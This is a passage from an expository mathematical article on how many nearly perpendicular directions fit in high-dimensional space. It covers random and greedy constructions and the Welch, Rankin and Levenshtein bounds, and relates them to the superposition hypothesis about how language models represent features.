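# Almost-orthogonal vectors in high dimensions and the number of features a neural network can hold

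## Overlap between directions, and why networks may need more directions than dimensions

Two directions are perpendicular, or orthogonal, when they meet at 90 degrees. A plane has room for two mutually perpendicular directions, ordinary space for three, and a space of d dimensions for d. If each pair only has to be within a few degrees of perpendicular, a plane still has room for only two directions and ordinary space for three, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions. For any fixed tolerance, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d.

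In coding theory and sphere packing, mathematicians study how many almost-orthogonal vectors fit in a space. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, have brought the question new attention. They work internally with long lists of numbers, and they seem to keep track of far more things than the lists have entries. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) notes that many of these models fall in a gap between existing results. Coding theorists tend to work out examples in a few dozen dimensions at most, while the general theorems describe what happens as the dimension grows without limit.

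### Overlaps and angles

A vector in d dimensions is a list of d numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. A unit vector has length 1, so unit vectors differ only in direction. The inner product of two vectors u and v, written ⟨u, v⟩, is the sum u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d. For unit vectors it equals the cosine of the angle between them, and is here called their overlap. An overlap of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. An overlap of 0.1 is an angle of about 84.3°, and an overlap of 0.01 is about 89.4°.

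The overlap also gives the part of one vector that lies along the other. If u and v have overlap 0.1, then v is 0.1 times u plus about 0.995 times some unit vector perpendicular to u. Squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, and by squared length u accounts for 1% of v. Luisto says that u "explains" 10% of v, which overstates the share.

The Gram matrix of a set of N unit vectors is the N × N table of their overlaps. Its diagonal entries are all 1, since each vector overlaps itself completely. The coherence of the set is the largest absolute value off the diagonal. For instance, three unit vectors in the plane at 120° to one another have a coherence of 0.5, because every off-diagonal entry is −0.5. A set is ε-almost-orthogonal if its coherence is at most ε, meaning that the overlap between any two different vectors lies between −ε and ε.

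The problem can also be stated using the Gram matrix, which would be the identity matrix (1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere) if the vectors were exactly perpendicular. The identity matrix of size N has rank N (all its rows are independent of one another), but the Gram matrix of vectors in d dimensions has rank at most d. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the Gram matrix of certain very evenly spread sets as a low-rank, entry-by-entry approximation to the identity. Finding how many almost-orthogonal vectors fit in d dimensions means finding the largest identity matrix that a Gram matrix of rank at most d can approximate with no entry off by more than ε.

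### The two-sided and the one-sided condition

Almost-orthogonality requires that overlaps be neither too positive nor too negative. Geometers more often set only an upper limit, and study spherical codes, which are sets of unit vectors whose pairwise overlaps are all at most a given value, however negative some may be. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩, so an upper limit on overlap sets a minimum distance between points on the sphere. Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst (2024), in *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds*, also describe the problem as packing equal circular caps onto the sphere, and note that finding the best arrangement remains unsolved in general.

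The two conditions differ even when the permitted overlap is zero. The two-sided condition allows only d vectors, while the one-sided condition allows 2d: d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. In three dimensions, these are the corners of an octahedron.

The same doubling works for any ε. If N vectors have pairwise absolute overlaps of at most ε, adding the negative of each gives a spherical code of 2N vectors with largest overlap at most ε. Two vectors in the code that come from different originals u and v have overlap ⟨u, v⟩ or −⟨u, v⟩, and neither exceeds ε. A vector and its own negative have overlap −1, which the one-sided condition allows. Conversely, if a spherical code with largest overlap at most ε contains the negative of each of its members, picking one vector from every opposite pair leaves an ε-almost-orthogonal set of half the size.

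In three dimensions, for example, the six axes through opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with 12 corners, have pairwise absolute overlaps of 1/√5, about 0.447. Cohn and colleagues proved that a certain spherical code of 1,050,624 points in 1,024 dimensions is the best possible for its size. Its points come in opposite pairs, and its largest overlap is 1/32. Taking one point from each pair gives 525,312 vectors, every two of which are within 1.8° of perpendicular.

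Halving any upper limit on the size of a spherical code therefore gives an upper limit on the size of an almost-orthogonal set. A large spherical code does not necessarily give a large almost-orthogonal set, because many of its pairs may have strongly negative overlaps.

### Vectors inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are mostly common words and fragments of words, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. The model first replaces each input token with a vector of d numbers from its embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Training sets these numbers, along with all the others in the network.

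The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the rule for the transformer, the standard design, as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the set of vectors at all positions in the text. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between positions, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of the outputs of all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its dimension d is the same at every layer, so everything the layers pass to one another through it has to share the same d numbers.

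The network ends with a second table, the unembedding table, which also has one vector per token. The score of each possible next token is the inner product of that token's vector with the final state of the residual stream, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities (*The Direction of Ignorance*, 2026).

The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. The sizes below come from Luisto, *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) and *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026). The last of these used Japanese-trained versions of the Llama 3.1, Gemma and gpt-oss models.

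| Model | Dimension d | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 50,304 | 98 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8,192 | 32,000 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 256,000 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 201,088 | 70 |

Luisto lists 768 dimensions for the smallest GPT-2, 12,288 for GPT-3 and 18,432 for Google's PaLM; the makers of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini have not disclosed theirs. Within a model family, d grows with model size while the vocabulary hardly changes (all the OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, have 50,272 tokens), so the token vectors are less crowded in larger models. This pattern is less consistent across families, because developers have also moved to larger vocabularies. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), whose model has 196,608 tokens, explain in *Solar Open Technical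 Report* that a larger vocabulary generally compresses text better and that the extra rows add almost no overhead in a model of more than 100 billion parameters.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the token vectors cannot all be perpendicular. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) points out that a table of all tokens' scores across many contexts therefore has rank at most d. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, produces 128,256 scores at each step, but they can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. This does not imply that token vectors must be *nearly* perpendicular. Training does not aim for that, and Luisto remarks that similarities between tokens are useful to a model, as well as differences.

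### Features, superposition and interference

The more interesting vectors are the ones that no table lists. Researchers who study the insides of networks suspect that the residual stream holds information about many properties of the text: that it is in French, say, or that it mentions a dog. A feature is such a property, and the working assumption is that the network represents it by a direction. If the N features have unit directions w₁, …, w_N and are present with strengths x₁, …, x_N, then the vector in the residual stream is approximately

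h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N

The definition of a feature is less settled than this formula suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and leaned towards defining features as the properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a coordinate of their own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. Any count of a model's features is therefore also vague.

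However one counts, there seem to be a lot of them. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the puzzle as one of a network with thousands of dimensions per layer that seems to know millions of distinct concepts. The superposition hypothesis is an answer to it: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not perpendicular but nearly so. The price is interference. The simplest way to find out how strongly feature 1 is present is a linear readout, which takes the inner product of h with w₁. That gives

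⟨w₁, h⟩ = x₁ + x₂⟨w₁, w₂⟩ + … + x_N⟨w₁, w_N⟩

and everything after x₁ is error. The error depends on the overlaps and also on how many of the strengths differ from zero. If k features are active, with strengths no greater than 1, and no absolute overlap exceeds ε, the error is at most kε. With ε = 0.1 and ten active features it could in the worst case be as large as the signal. This is why the hypothesis leans so heavily on sparsity, meaning that any given piece of text activates only a few of the features. Most text is not in French and does not mention a dog.

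Five features in a plane illustrate the trade-off. If their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.309, while non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart and overlap by −0.809. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a small network they trained on five features, each absent 90% of the time.

Suppose only feature 1 is active, at strength 1. The five linear readouts are then 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, and only the first should be nonzero. Many networks contain a simple nonlinear step, the ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. This removes the two large errors. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU removes the two small ones as well, but reduces the correct readout to 0.69. The pentagon also shows why the one-sided condition matters for networks. Its coherence is high, at 0.809, but its largest overlap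 as a spherical code is only 0.309, and a ReLU removes the errors from negative overlaps as long as only one feature is active at a time.

When two features are active, the result depends on which two. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readout for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of 1, which Levine gives as an example of a modest and tolerable error, and the readouts for the three inactive features are all negative. If features 1 and 3 are active at strength 1, their vectors add up to exactly the vector that feature 2 would produce alone at strength 0.618, so no readout method can distinguish the two cases from the vector alone. When all five features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when no features are active.

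*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In "alternating" interference, one feature is present and makes an absent one look slightly present. In "simultaneous" interference, both are present and each distorts the reading of the other. If features occur independently with probability p, the frequency of alternating interference is proportional to p and that of simultaneous interference to p², so simultaneous interference is very rare when features are rare. It never occurs between features that cannot be present together, such as two different words in the same place.

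According to Ivanitskiy and colleagues, superposition should be useful when there are far fewer active features than dimensions, far fewer dimensions than features, and far fewer features than patterns they can form. The number of patterns grows quickly. If at most three of 100 features are active at once, they can form 166,751 patterns.

### Which parts are hypotheses

The statements about angles, Gram matrices and pentagons are geometry and hold for any vectors. Token vectors outnumber dimensions because of how the models are designed. The rest consists of three separate conjectures about what training produces: that features correspond to single directions, that there are more than d features, and that their directions are nearly perpendicular.

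Barez and colleagues class both the linear picture and superposition as hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proved. Two findings support the linear picture: simple linear readouts succeed for many concepts, and adding a direction to the residual stream can change a model's output in the expected way. But researchers have also found representations that need several dimensions or run along curves, so the linear picture looks like a good approximation for only some concepts.

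Neurons, the single coordinates of a network's internal vectors, often respond to several unrelated things. This observation first suggested superposition, but it is weaker evidence than it may appear. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that turning two perpendicular feature directions by 45° makes each of two neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap and the features don't interfere. They therefore define superposition by the directions themselves, and also require that a single method of reading recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what their small networks imply for real ones.

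The geometric question is how many directions fit in d dimensions with tolerance ε. A separate question is whether that number is what limits a network. The pentagon gives some reason to doubt it, since the same five directions work well or fail completely depending on which features are active together.

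## How random vectors prove that exponentially many almost-orthogonal directions exist

We can prove that a space has room for many almost-orthogonal directions without listing them. It is enough to show that any two directions picked at random are very likely to be nearly perpendicular. This is true in several thousand dimensions, though not in three, because almost all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator.

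### Where the area of a sphere lies

If we treat any unit vector u as the north pole of a sphere, the overlap of another unit vector with u is that vector's height above the equator. In three dimensions, the band between heights −0.1 and 0.1 covers exactly 10% of the sphere. In 256 dimensions the same band covers 89%, in 768 dimensions 99.4%, and in 4,096 dimensions all but about one part in seven billion.

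Any vector could have served as the pole, so almost all the area lies near every other equator too. A single point can lie near many equators at once. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so it can have an overlap of size 0.1 or more with at most 100 of the d coordinate axes. In 4,096 dimensions, it therefore lies near the equators of at least 3,996 axes.

The same sum gives the typical size of an overlap. By symmetry, the squares of the d coordinates of a random unit vector all have the same average, 1/d, so a typical overlap is about 1/√d. That is 0.036 in 768 dimensions, 0.016 in 4,096 and 0.009 in 12,288. Strictly, 1/√d is the root mean square overlap, though Luisto calls it the expected overlap. The average overlap is zero because positive and negative overlaps cancel, and the average absolute overlap is about 0.8/√d.

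Mathematicians call this crowding of area "concentration of measure". Paul Lévy found that, among all regions with a given share of the sphere's area, a round cap gains the least area when a border of fixed width is added. A hemisphere is a cap, and in high dimensions a hemisphere plus a narrow border covers nearly the whole sphere, so the same must hold for any region with half the area. Vitali Milman turned the idea into a general method in the early 1970s. Counting almost-orthogonal directions requires only the simplest case, a bound on the area of a cap, which has a short proof.

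### How rare a large overlap is

If v is a unit vector chosen uniformly at random, then for any fixed unit vector u

P(|⟨u, v⟩| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2)

The vectors whose overlap with u is at least ε form a cap around u. Joining every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere gives a solid cone with a rounded base, and the cone's share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's area. If ε is no more than about 0.7, the cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1−ε²) centred at εu, with the rim of the cap on the smaller ball's surface and the tip of the cone inside it. Volume grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the cap covers at most (1−ε²)^(d/2) of the sphere's area. Because 1−x never exceeds e^(−x), this is at most exp(−dε²/2). The opposite cap, where overlaps are −ε or less, has the same area, so the two caps together cover at most 2exp(−dε²/2) of the sphere. For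 larger ε, a different ball gives the same bound.

At ε = 0.1, the smaller ball has a radius of about 0.995. Volume scales with the radius raised to the power of the dimension, so in 4,096 dimensions the smaller ball has only about one part in 870 million of the unit ball's volume.

The squared overlap of two random unit vectors exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2. Drawing d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length gives a uniformly random unit vector. Its squared overlap with the first axis is the first number squared divided by the sum of all d squares, and such a ratio has a Beta distribution. Equivalently, the overlap t has a density proportional to (1−t²)^((d−3)/2). In three dimensions the exponent is zero and every height is equally likely, which is why the band covered exactly 10%. In high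 dimensions the density is close to a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d.

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the exact probability of an overlap larger than ε is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound from the cone argument is 16 times larger.

### Counting pairs of random vectors

Now draw N unit vectors independently at random. They form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is fewer than N²/2. The probability that at least one pair breaks the limit cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for each pair, a step known as the union bound. The chance of any failure is therefore less than

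(N²/2) × 2·exp(−dε²/2) = N²·exp(−dε²/2)

If N is at most exp(dε²/4), the chance of failure is below 1. Some draws must then succeed, so an ε-almost-orthogonal set of that size exists. With a tenth as many vectors, the chance of failure is below 1%, so a single random draw will almost certainly succeed.

In *Random Superposition*, Edmonds (2024) applies this argument to the feature directions of a neural network. He calculates at least a one-half chance of success for the full exp(dε²/4) vectors, but omits the factor of 2 that accounts for both positive and negative overlaps. With that factor, the argument proves only that the chance is above zero, which is enough to show that such a set of vectors exists.

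Solving the formula for the overlap shows that the largest overlap to expect among N random vectors in d dimensions is about √(4 ln N / d). In 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.116 for a million vectors and only 0.142 for a billion. Dimension matters much more than the number of vectors. A million random vectors in 768 dimensions have a largest overlap of about 0.27. These figures are for the worst pair in the set. A given vector's largest overlap with any other is typically smaller by a factor of √2, or 0.082 for the million vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

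### Filling the sphere greedily

A different argument gives roughly the square of that count. Start with any unit vector. It rules out all vectors whose overlap with it is above ε or below −ε, which make up two opposite caps. Pick any vector outside those caps, and it rules out two more. Continue until no vector is left to pick. The N pairs of caps now cover the whole sphere, so N times the area share of one pair must be at least 1. That share is at most 2(1−ε²)^(d/2), and hence

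N ≥ ½(1−ε²)^(−d/2) ≥ ½·exp(dε²/2)

In *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions*, Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018) credit the argument to Chabauty, Shannon and Wyner, who used various forms of it for spherical codes. Each vector in a spherical code rules out only one cap, so the factor of ½ disappears. Jenssen and colleagues also give the area of a cap more precisely. In terms of ε, its share of the sphere approaches (1−ε²)^((d−1)/2) / (ε√(2πd)) as d grows. The extra factor in the denominator raises the count further.

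The rate here is the natural logarithm of the count, divided by d. The union bound gives a rate of ε²/4. The greedy argument gives −½ ln(1−ε²), which *The Rate of the Delsarte Bound for Binary Codes and Spheres* (2026) calls the Shannon exponent and which is about ε²/2 for small ε. At ε = 0.1, the greedy count doubles with every 138 extra dimensions and the union-bound count with every 277.

The union bound gives fewer vectors than the greedy argument because it requires a draw with no bad pairs. If two random vectors overlap too much with probability p, bad pairs start to appear once N is around 1/√p, for the same reason that 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday likely among 365 days. But if we draw 1/p vectors, we expect only about 1/(2p) bad pairs, and removing one vector from each leaves about 1/(2p) vectors, half the greedy count. The greedy argument's advantage therefore comes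 almost entirely from discarding bad candidates rather than from careful placement.

### What the counts come to at the sizes of real models

The table gives both counts, to two significant figures, for the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3. The last column gives the greedy count recalculated with the exact areas of the caps.

| d | ε | Union bound, exp(dε²/4) | Greedy, ½(1−ε²)^(−d/2) | Greedy, exact areas |
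|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 6.0 |
| 768 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 24 | 180 |
| 4,096 | 0.05 | 13 | 84 | 730 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 28,000 | 430 million | 7.1 billion |
| 12,288 | 0.05 | 2,200 | 2.4 million | 34 million |
| 12,288 | 0.1 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 9.1 × 10²⁷ |

At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the greedy count for a spherical code, (1−ε²)^(−d/2), is about 870 million. The two-sided condition halves this count.

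In the first three rows, both arguments guarantee fewer vectors than there are dimensions, even though an orthonormal basis, a set of d perpendicular unit vectors, has no overlap at all. Luisto points out that in 768 dimensions one can add two more vectors to the basis, one whose coordinates are all 1/√768 and one whose coordinates alternate between 1/√768 and −1/√768. Each has an overlap of 0.036 in absolute value with every basis vector, so at least 770 vectors fit at ε = 0.05, while the greedy argument guarantees only six.

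The exponential bounds are useful only when they exceed d, the number of exactly orthogonal directions. The union bound reaches d at ε = 2√(ln d / d), which is 0.19 in 768 dimensions, 0.09 in 4,096 and 0.055 in 12,288. The greedy bound reaches it at roughly √(2 ln d / d), which is 0.13, 0.064 and 0.039 in the same dimensions. The claim that a space holds exponentially many almost-orthogonal directions is therefore informative only if ε is well above √(ln d / d). The counts climb steeply just above that threshold. In 4,096 dimensions, doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the exact greedy count from 730 to 7.1 billion.

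### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Many accounts of superposition cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for this count. By this lemma, any N points, in however many dimensions, can be mapped linearly into d dimensions without changing any squared distance between them by more than a fraction δ, provided that d is greater than 8 ln N / δ². Applied to N perpendicular unit vectors and the origin, it yields N almost-orthogonal vectors in d dimensions. The citation is natural, since the usual proof also relies on random directions and concentration of measure, but the lemma gives far too low a count. An error of δ in the squared distances allows an overlap of about 2δ, so δ has to be half of ε, and the count is only about exp(dε²/32). For overlaps of up to 1/3 in 768 dimensions, the union bound guarantees 1.8 billion vectors, but Luisto calculates that the lemma guarantees only 13. At ε = 0.1,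 by his calculation, the lemma does not beat an orthonormal basis until d is close to 30,000. Other textbooks and lecture notes that he cites have constants of 16, 20 or even 200 in place of 8, which would lower the count further. The lemma gives a weaker bound because it has to preserve the distances within an arbitrary set of points, whereas here the points can be chosen freely.

### Later gains

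Mathematicians have since improved the greedy count for spherical codes, but only in the factor multiplying the exponential. Jenssen and colleagues were the first to gain a factor proportional to d. They used a model of a gas from physics, in which the particles are non-overlapping caps on a sphere, and studied the average number of caps in a random arrangement. They considered how much of a random point's neighbourhood the caps centred further away leave open. If the open part is usually large, many caps will have their centres there. If it is usually small, the neighbourhood often contains no centres, and the model's equations then require a large number of caps overall. The average is high in either case, and some arrangement must have at least that many caps.

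When the largest allowed overlap is ε, their theorem multiplies the greedy count by about d·ln((1+ε)/√(1+2ε)). *New lower bounds on kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (Gil Fernández, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model but finds a more direct lower bound on the expected number of caps centred near the random point, which raises the factor to (d/2)·ln(1+ε). *A new lower bound for sphere packing* (Campos, Jenssen and colleagues, 2023) then raises it to (d ln d)/2.

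Campos and colleagues use a more careful version of throwing away bad vectors. They scatter an enormous number of random candidate points and link any two that are too close, making them neighbours. The task is to find a large set of candidates with no links between them. If each candidate has at most Δ neighbours, a greedy choice keeps about one in Δ. They proved that one can keep ln Δ times as many, so long as no two candidates share too many neighbours. They build the set by picking a small random batch, deleting the batch's neighbours and repeating. Since Δ is roughly d^(d/2), ln Δ gives the factor of (d ln d)/2.

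At d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the three factors would be about 17, 195 and 17,000. These figures are only indicative, because the theorems describe the limit of large d. If the largest factor already applied at this size, it would have about the same effect as adding 1,900 dimensions. As d grows, though, the exponential term grows much faster than this factor. All three theorems are about spherical codes, so they do not automatically give equally large sets under the two-sided condition.

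Work on the related problem of packing equal balls in flat space has progressed in the same way. The simplest argument gives a packing that fills a fraction 2^(−d) of the space. According to *Stochastically evolving ellipsoids with symmetries* (2026), Klartag recently improved this by a factor of order d², more than the d ln d gained by Campos and colleagues. But Klartag's packings are lattices, which are repeating grids of points, and Campos and colleagues note that the earlier lattice constructions do not adapt to the sphere. Better exponents remain conjectural even in flat space. In *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound on the Sphere Packing Density*, Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026) gain a factor of d^β for any fixed β above 1, but they assume an unproved conjecture about which statistical patterns real packings can have.

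### No ceiling

All these arguments show that at least a certain number of vectors fits, but the true maximum can be far larger. For example, in dimension 1,024 with overlaps of at most 1/32, the greedy argument with exact areas guarantees only four vectors, while 525,312 come from Cohn and colleagues' spherical code.

An upper bound on the number of almost-orthogonal vectors requires a proof that covers every possible arrangement, random or not. For spherical codes, such bounds fell by an exponential factor in August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced the result, and *Comments on the recent improvements of the MRRW bounds* (2026) discusses it.

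## The Welch and Rankin bounds on how small the largest overlap can be

The simplest upper bounds on the number of almost-orthogonal vectors come from adding up all the overlaps in a set, or their squares, and finding the smallest possible total. The total determines the average over pairs, and the largest value must be at least the average.

### Rankin's bounds

The squared length of the sum of N unit vectors equals the sum of all the entries in their Gram matrix. The diagonal entries add up to N, and the other entries are the overlaps of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of different vectors. A squared length cannot be negative, so these overlaps add up to at least −N, and their average is at least −1/(N−1). Therefore, in any dimension, at least one pair has an overlap of −1/(N−1) or more.

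Three vectors at 120° reach this limit, with overlaps of −1/2, and so do vectors from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its four corners, with overlaps of −1/3. In general, N vectors reach the limit only if they point to the corners of a regular simplex, the counterpart of the triangle and tetrahedron in higher dimensions. A simplex with N corners needs N−1 dimensions, so at most d+1 vectors can reach the limit in d dimensions.

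With d+2 vectors, the overlaps cannot even all be negative. We can choose d+2 coefficients, not all zero, so that both their sum and the weighted sum of the vectors are zero, because these conditions are d+1 linear equations in d+2 unknowns. Since the coefficients sum to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives a vector x that is both a positive combination of some of the vectors and a positive combination of others. If all overlaps were negative, the inner product of these two combinations would be negative, but it equals the squared length of x, which cannot be negative.

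If overlaps can be zero as well as negative, the maximum number of vectors rises to 2d, which d perpendicular vectors and their negatives reach. For any N from d+2 to 2d, the best spherical code therefore has a largest overlap of exactly zero. R. A. Rankin proved these results in 1955, but Böröczky, Böröczky and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of the simplex bound for packings by equal spherical caps*, credit the simplex case to Jung. They also report that Davenport and Hajós set the limit of 2d as a problem, which several other mathematicians solved at about the same time.

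### The Welch bound, line by line

In Rankin's sum, strongly negative overlaps cancel positive ones. The two-sided condition forbids large overlaps of either sign, so it makes sense to square the overlaps before adding them. The proof uses the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix G, which are the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Gv = λv. Since G is a symmetric N × N matrix, it has N eigenvalues, counting repetitions.

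1. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is N. The trace of a matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues, so λ₁ + … + λ_N = N.
2. G has rank at most d, so at most d of the eigenvalues differ from zero.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of d numbers with sum N add up to at least N²/d. So λ₁² + … + λ_N² ≥ N²/d.
4. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of G², which equals the sum of the squares of all entries of G. The squared overlaps, diagonal included, therefore add up to at least N²/d.
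5. The diagonal contributes N. That leaves at least N²/d − N = N(N−d)/d for the N(N−1) ordered pairs of different vectors.
6. The largest squared overlap is at least the average one. Dividing gives

ε² ≥ (N−d) / (d(N−1))

The square root of the right-hand side is the Welch bound. The engineer L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for use in multichannel communications. Researchers in several other fields have also found it, and *Game of Sloanes* (Jasper, King and Mixon, 2019) lists five names for it.

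A set meets the bound if and only if steps 3 and 6 both hold with equality. Equality at step 3 requires d equal nonzero eigenvalues, and equality at step 6 requires all absolute overlaps to be equal. Sets with both properties are called equiangular tight frames. One example is the six axes of the icosahedron, whose absolute overlaps are all 1/√5. The pentagon gives equality at step 3, since its squared overlaps add up to the minimum of 7.5, but its absolute overlaps are unequal. Its coherence is 0.809, above the Welch bound of 0.612 for five vectors in a plane.

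Step 4 also gives a proof of Rankin's limit of 2d. The sum of t + t² over all entries t of the Gram matrix is at least N²/d, because the entries add up to at least zero and their squares to at least N²/d. Each diagonal entry contributes 2 to this sum. If no overlap is positive, every other entry contributes t(1+t), which is zero or less. So 2N ≥ N²/d, which gives N ≤ 2d. Böröczky and colleagues show by a similar calculation that the limit still holds with positive overlaps, as long as they are below 1/(2d²−d).

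Such limits also apply to error-correcting codes. If any two binary codewords of length d differ in at least half their places, replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns them into vectors with no positive overlap, so there are at most 2d codewords. *Proof of a Geometric Lemma* (Kundu and Rudra, 2007) uses a more general version of this argument to prove the Plotkin bound on code size.

### Getting Welch's bound from Rankin's

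The Welch bound is also Rankin's simplex bound in a larger space. Jasper and colleagues attribute this derivation to Neil Sloane and his co-authors. Replace each unit vector u by the d × d table of all products of two of its coordinates. The inner product of the tables for u and v is ⟨u, v⟩². Subtracting 1/d from each diagonal entry removes the part that all the tables share, and after rescaling to length 1 their overlap is

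(⟨u, v⟩² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d)

By Rankin's first argument, the largest of these is at least −1/(N−1), and solving for ⟨u, v⟩² gives the Welch bound.

This derivation also shows that a set of more than d(d+1)/2 vectors cannot meet the Welch bound. The tables are symmetric and have trace zero, so they lie in a space of d(d+1)/2 − 1 dimensions, where a simplex has at most d(d+1)/2 corners. With more vectors than that, some pair of tables must have an overlap of zero or more, so some pair of vectors has an absolute overlap of at least 1/√d. Jasper and colleagues call this the orthoplex bound.

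### How many vectors fit below 1/√d

Solving the Welch bound for N gives

N ≤ d(1−ε²) / (1−dε²), if ε is less than 1/√d

Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, note that this is below 2d whenever ε is at most 1/√(2d). In 768 dimensions, where 1/√d is about 0.0361, the limits are as follows:

| Largest allowed overlap ε | Most vectors in 768 dimensions |
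|---|---|
| 0.01 | 831 |
| 0.02 | 1,108 |
| 0.03 | 2,484 |
| 0.035 | 12,957 |
| 0.036 | 164,170 |

A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows at most 63 vectors beyond an orthonormal basis. Even one extra vector requires an overlap of 1/d, which the simplex achieves. For slightly larger sets the Welch bound is a little too low, and *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes*, by Bukh and Cox, gives a better one. For d+2 vectors, their bound requires an overlap of at least 3/(2d+1), about 6% more than Welch's. According to Jasper and colleagues, the Bukh-Cox bound is better only until N exceeds d by some multiple of √d.

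### Ideal and random vectors at the size of GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 has 50,257 token vectors in 768 dimensions. The Welch bound for that many unit vectors is 0.0358, so in any arrangement at least one pair has an absolute overlap at least that large. Random unit vectors have a root mean square overlap of 1/√768, or 0.0361, which is less than 1% higher, so on average they are spread almost as well as possible.

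The largest overlap among these random vectors would typically be about 0.22, six times the Welch bound. (The rough formula √(4 ln N / d) gives 0.24.) By the exact areas of the caps, about 28 of the 1.26 billion pairs should overlap by more than 0.2. In an ideal set, every overlap would be 0.0358 or −0.0358. Random overlaps have almost the same mean square, but they follow a bell curve, and with so many pairs, some land six standard deviations from the mean.

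No set of this size can have a largest overlap below the bound, but the bound does not show that any set reaches it. GPT-2's token vectors are far from the bound. Luisto measured an average overlap of 0.27 between them, which is more than the largest overlap in a typical random set.

The root mean square overlap of random vectors is close to the Welch bound only when there are many more vectors than dimensions. With N = 2d, the bound is about 0.71/√d, while the root mean square overlap of random vectors is still 1/√d.

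The average also matters for a network that reads many features at once. Shi and colleagues consider N uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, each read by an inner product with its own direction. The mean squared error per feature is then at least (N−d)/d times that variance, whatever the directions. For 50,257 features in 768 dimensions, this factor is about 64.

### Where the Welch bound is weak

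As N grows, the Welch bound rises towards a limit of 1/√d. In 768 dimensions it is about 0.0361 for both a million and a trillion vectors. Once N is far above d², the bound therefore gives almost no information about how the largest overlap depends on N.

A bound by Levenshtein takes over when N exceeds d(d+1)/2:

ε² ≥ (3N − d(d+2)) / ((N−d)(d+2))

Setting ε to 1/√d and solving for N gives at most d(d+2)/2 vectors. In 1,024 dimensions that is 525,312, the same number that comes from the spherical code of Cohn and colleagues, so no larger set is possible under the two-sided condition either. For a million vectors in 768 dimensions, Levenshtein's bound says the largest overlap must be at least 0.056. The bound also levels off as N grows, at √(3/(d+2)), or 0.062 in 768 dimensions.

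### Higher powers of the overlaps

Welch's paper contained a whole family of bounds, and later ones in the family keep rising as N grows. Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive them all by applying the six steps to tensor powers. The m-th tensor power of a vector is the list of all products of m of its coordinates, repeats allowed, and the inner product of two such lists is ⟨u, v⟩^m. The lists have dᵐ entries, but many are equal because the order of the factors makes no difference. They therefore span a space of at most

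D = (d+m−1)! / (m!(d−1)!)

dimensions. The Gram matrix of the tensor powers still has 1s on its diagonal, and its rank is at most D. The same argument gives

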